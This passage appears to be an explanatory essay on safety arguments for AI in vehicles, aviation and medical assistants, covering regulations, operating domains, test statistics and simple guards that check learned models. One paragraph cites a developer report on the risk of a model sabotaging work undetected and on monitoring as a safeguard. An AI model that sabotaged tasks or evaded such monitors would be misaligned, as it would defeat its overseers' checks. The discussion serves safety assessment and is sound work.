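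Such indicators can give a warning before anyone is hurt. GlobalAutoRegs, an online index of papers on vehicle regulation, summarises a European Commission test on data from 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, slightly better than the 0.832 for time to collision.

Recent work on safety arguments, such as *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), also cites ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles. The specification extends the older standards to components that learn from data. Developers derive safety requirements for the learned component from the vehicle's safety requirements, and must justify their training and test data as well as their design. For a pedestrian detector, they might have to show that the test images include enough children and wheelchair users in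 every light condition the operating domain allows.

### The state of driving and aviation rules

In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). There are two versions because countries belong to different treaties. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for parties to a 1998 agreement, including the United States, and each party decides how much of it to put into national law. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals.

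Regulation 185 is not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027.

*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, summarises the draft global regulation. Under the draft, a manufacturer must describe the operating domain, submit a safety case and monitor its vehicles after release. It must also run an audited safety management system covering how the company handles safety from design onwards. The draft states that the automated vehicle's driving "shall not cause a collision", but it sets no numerical threshold. A March session report on GlobalAutoRegs confirms that both drafts rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on safety management, safety arguments and monitoring. This approach suits a technology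 that no fixed set of tests could cover, but it leaves regulators to judge whether a safety argument is good.

Countries are still working out how to do that. In papers from September and October 2026 that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, Britain lists requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching assessment. Japan raises concerns about end-to-end systems, in which one model does everything from perception to decisions, because investigators may not be able to find out why such a system crashed.

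NHTSA asked the public about the draft in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), but the UN vote doesn't change American law. The agency is separately updating its voluntary guidance and will take comments until at least July 2027. The European Union already has rules, published on EUR-Lex, under which authorities assess whether a manufacturer's safety concept covers the relevant scenarios, hazards and risks.

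European aviation is further behind on machine learning. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, published its first AI proposal in November 2025. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and leaves generative AI for later. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. The industry's standard for machine learning in aircraft, ED-324, is still a draft, and EUROCAE's *WG 114* gives its target date as 31 December 2026. Aviation regulators also rely on a boundary. In a 2026 paper, EASA asks for evidence that an AI system performs safely "within its declared operational domain".

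### Where the argument needs a bounded domain

The operating domain largely determines which hazards developers have to consider. If a taxi is confined to a warm city, they don't need to analyze black ice. The domain also determines which scenarios to test and how often each should appear, because developers can count cyclists and roadworks on particular streets but not on roads in general.

The acceptable rate of harm also depends on the domain, because the human benchmark differs so much between cities. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal for the UN's guidance, counts a performance problem as an unreasonable risk only if its frequency and severity make it one "within the declared ODD".

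Even in a bounded domain, someone must decide how strict the target accident rate should be. Bloomfield and Rushby put the fatal accident rate on American roads at a little over 10 per billion miles. They quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who said that even a tenfold reduction in Germany's 3,200 annual deaths would be a "disaster" if driverless cars caused the remaining 320. They think the target might therefore have to be 100 or even 1,000 times better than human drivers, close to the standard for airliners. That may be a realistic view of public opinion, but such a strict target would also exclude driverless taxis that could already prevent many deaths.

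Test driving alone can't establish rates this low in advance. If a system has run for $n$ hours without failing and nothing else is known about it, then, treating all failure rates as equally likely beforehand, the chance of another $m$ hours without failure is

$$P = \frac{n}{n+m}$$

This is 50% for another $n$ hours and only 9% for another $10n$.

Aircraft engineers can support stronger claims than testing alone allows because they also study the design. If this study makes them 95% confident that the system contains no faults, then after $n$ hours without failure, the chance of another $10n$ hours without failure is at least 96%, however often a fault would cause failures. Bloomfield and Rushby use this kind of reasoning to argue that 10,000 hours of testing can support a claim about the next 100,000. Experience from the first year of service can then support a claim about the second.

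Nearly all of that 96% comes from the engineers' initial 95%. Developers of a neural network can't claim anything similar, since they don't understand well enough how it works and usually know that it makes some mistakes. They have to base their safety case more on the operating domain and on other parts of the system that limit the harm from those mistakes.

### The same steps for a language model

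A safety argument for a general chatbot fails at the first step because, as Bloomfield and Rushby point out, the chatbot's developers would have to consider every possible use. Limiting the same model to one task, such as booking hospital appointments, makes most of the steps possible.

| Step | General chatbot | Appointment assistant |
|---|---|---|
| List the hazards | Almost any harm that advice or text can cause | Wrong booking, leaked record, missed emergency |
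| Sample the scenarios | The mix of requests is very wide and keeps changing | Past calls and messages to the hospital |
| Set an acceptable rate | One error may be harmless and the next fatal | Comparison with human receptionists |
| Choose a fallback | Depends on the request | Transfer to staff, or emergency services |

Engineers often list hazards by going through a system's outputs and asking what would happen if each were late, wrong or absent. For AI, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding phrases such as "is a lie" and "is biased". The hospital could check its assistant this way in a few days, starting with a late reply to a patient with chest pain. A narrow task also removes some hazards. For example, an appointment assistant never needs to explain how to make a chemical weapon.

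A random sample of conversations may include too few emergencies to show how often the assistant misses them. Suppose staff check 3,000 randomly chosen conversations and find no missed emergencies. By the rule of three, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations contain one. But if only 1 conversation in 200 involves an emergency, the sample included about 15, and the assistant could still be missing up to 18% of them. The hospital would need a separate test made up of emergencies. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that ordinary AI benchmarks don't count as statistically valid tests, because valid tests must be a random sample of real use.

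Developers of general models can't limit what people ask, so their published risk reports mostly focus on catastrophic harms, such as help with biological weapons. In a 2025 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4 was very low. Its main reasons were that the model probably had no consistent dangerous goals and that it lacked the ability to carry out complex sabotage undetected. When OpenAI released its ChatGPT agent the same year, it assumed as a precaution that the system might be dangerously capable in biology, and its safety argument relied instead on safeguards such as monitoring and refusals.

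A safety argument based on a model's lack of some ability no longer holds when a more capable model replaces it. An argument based on safeguards can still hold for the new model, but developers have to keep testing the safeguards against new attacks. Neither argument covers everyday harms, such as bad advice about chest pain. Bloomfield and Rushby complain that people who speak of "existential risk" often rely on testing and simulated attacks, which provide much weaker evidence than is required for aircraft software.

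### Trusting a simple guard

Bloomfield and Rushby don't think anyone can provide strong assurance for a large learned model. They would rely instead on a guard, a simpler device that checks the model's behaviour and intervenes when it becomes dangerous. The safety case then mainly has to show that the guard works.

Their main example, which they develop in Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, is automatic emergency braking. In its simplest form, radar measures the distance $d$ to an obstacle, and the car brakes when

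$$d < v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Here $v$ is the speed at which the car is approaching a stationary obstacle, $\tau$ is the delay before the brakes act and $a$ is the deceleration. At 54 km/h, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and hard braking of 7 metres per second squared, the car must trigger the brakes about 19 metres from the obstacle.

Automatic emergency braking systems follow a rule that doesn't depend on whether the obstacle is a van or a cow, so engineers can analyse it thoroughly within a small operational design domain, such as forward collisions on highways at less than 80 miles per hour. Bloomfield and Rushby call this a micro-ODD. The United States will require these systems on new cars and light trucks by September 2029.

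This guard prevents only some crashes. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which current systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and useless against sideways collisions at junctions. Hard braking can also cause a crash if another car is close behind.

False alarms are a further problem. Suppose the main software recognises an object as a cardboard box and decides to drive over it, but the emergency brake detects only an obstacle and stops the car hard. Bloomfield and Rushby would add a layer in between, which uses machine learning to notice the object earlier and change lanes as a precaution. Nobody has to prove that this layer is safe, because its job is to make emergency braking rare. Nuclear power stations similarly have a limiting system that usually acts before an emergency shutdown is necessary.

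### When the guard needs perception

Some guards need no learned perception. A guard that keeps a drone inside a block of airspace needs only conventional navigation, and ordinary software can take over if the drone strays. But a guard that checks whether a taxi's planned path is safe needs data on where pedestrians are. If that data comes from the taxi's main perception software, the guard will also miss any pedestrian the software misses.

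The sensors on the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the software then classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle, something else and unknown, so it never determined where she was going. A guard that relied on those classifications would have had the same problem.

A guard could have its own sensors and simpler software that puts a safety margin around every object without identifying it. If the main system and the guard each fail once in 10,000 encounters, independently, both fail once in 100 million. But if 1% of the main system's failures happen in scenes where the guard also fails, such as when a person is lying under a vehicle, both fail about once in a million encounters, 100 times as often. Engineers can detect some signs of dependence between the two systems, but no feasible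 amount of testing could show that they are independent to this degree.

Bloomfield and Rushby see promise in software that predicts what its sensors should detect next and treats a large mismatch as a warning. If a car ahead suddenly vanishes from view, something undetected, such as a white truck against clouds, may be hiding it. They expect this method to justify only modest confidence, so they still want a conventional emergency backup.

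The surest solution is to narrow the domain until the safeguard no longer depends on learned perception, for example by running a shuttle on its own isolated track.

Guards for language models have a similar weakness. The code in the insulin app, for example, can't detect when the model has recorded a blood-sugar reading wrongly. Repeated tests measure how often an agent succeeds at a given task, so Bloomfield and Rushby overstate the problem when they call language models "completely unpredictable" on the grounds that they have no explicit model of the world. Their case for guards doesn't depend on this claim, because even a predictable 1% failure rate can be unacceptable when lives are at stake.

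### Whether to keep generative AI out of life-critical systems

Cummings argues in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* that generative AI should not be used in weapons or any other safety-critical system until developers can reliably predict its false outputs. Her definition of safety-critical includes systems that could indirectly cause injury or death, so it would probably cover the hospital assistant.

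Much of her evidence comes from GPT-4, which is long out of date. In one study, it produced a successful plan in only about 12% of attempts without human help. Her more durable argument is that nobody can predict when a model will make something up, and that this adds uncertainty to already uncertain situations.

Carchidi (2026), in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, extends the objection to machine learning in general, including self-driving cars, because complex learned models come without guarantees of accuracy or consistency. He recommends spending $1.5 billion over five years on systems that combine learning with explicit rules. Waymo's taxis have no such guarantee, yet they have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, so requiring one would probably have led to more injuries.

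It follows from Bloomfield and Rushby's work, however, that a system can be safe without a trustworthy model inside it. If the system has good guards, its safety depends only on weak assumptions about the AI. The insulin app applies this principle by using ordinary code to calculate the dose. A ban on generative AI would rule out the app even if the code and a direct connection to a glucose meter prevented every dangerous dose.

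Cummings's position is strongest where no simple check exists. Her example is a factory in Iraq that American forces bombed in 1991. A sign in English identified it as a baby milk plant, but the United States said it made biological weapons. People still disagree about whether it was a legitimate target. A guard could keep a weapon inside a permitted area, but it would need the same judgement as the system it checks to decide whether to bomb the factory.

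The dispute is therefore about whether a particular use has a check that is simpler than the task and a safe state to fall back on. A rule requiring both would exclude the bombing decision and could allow the insulin app. It would also apply to driverless cars, which Cummings described as free of generative AI "at least for now". Waymo's taxis already contain a vision-language model, but separate software checks the path before the car follows it.
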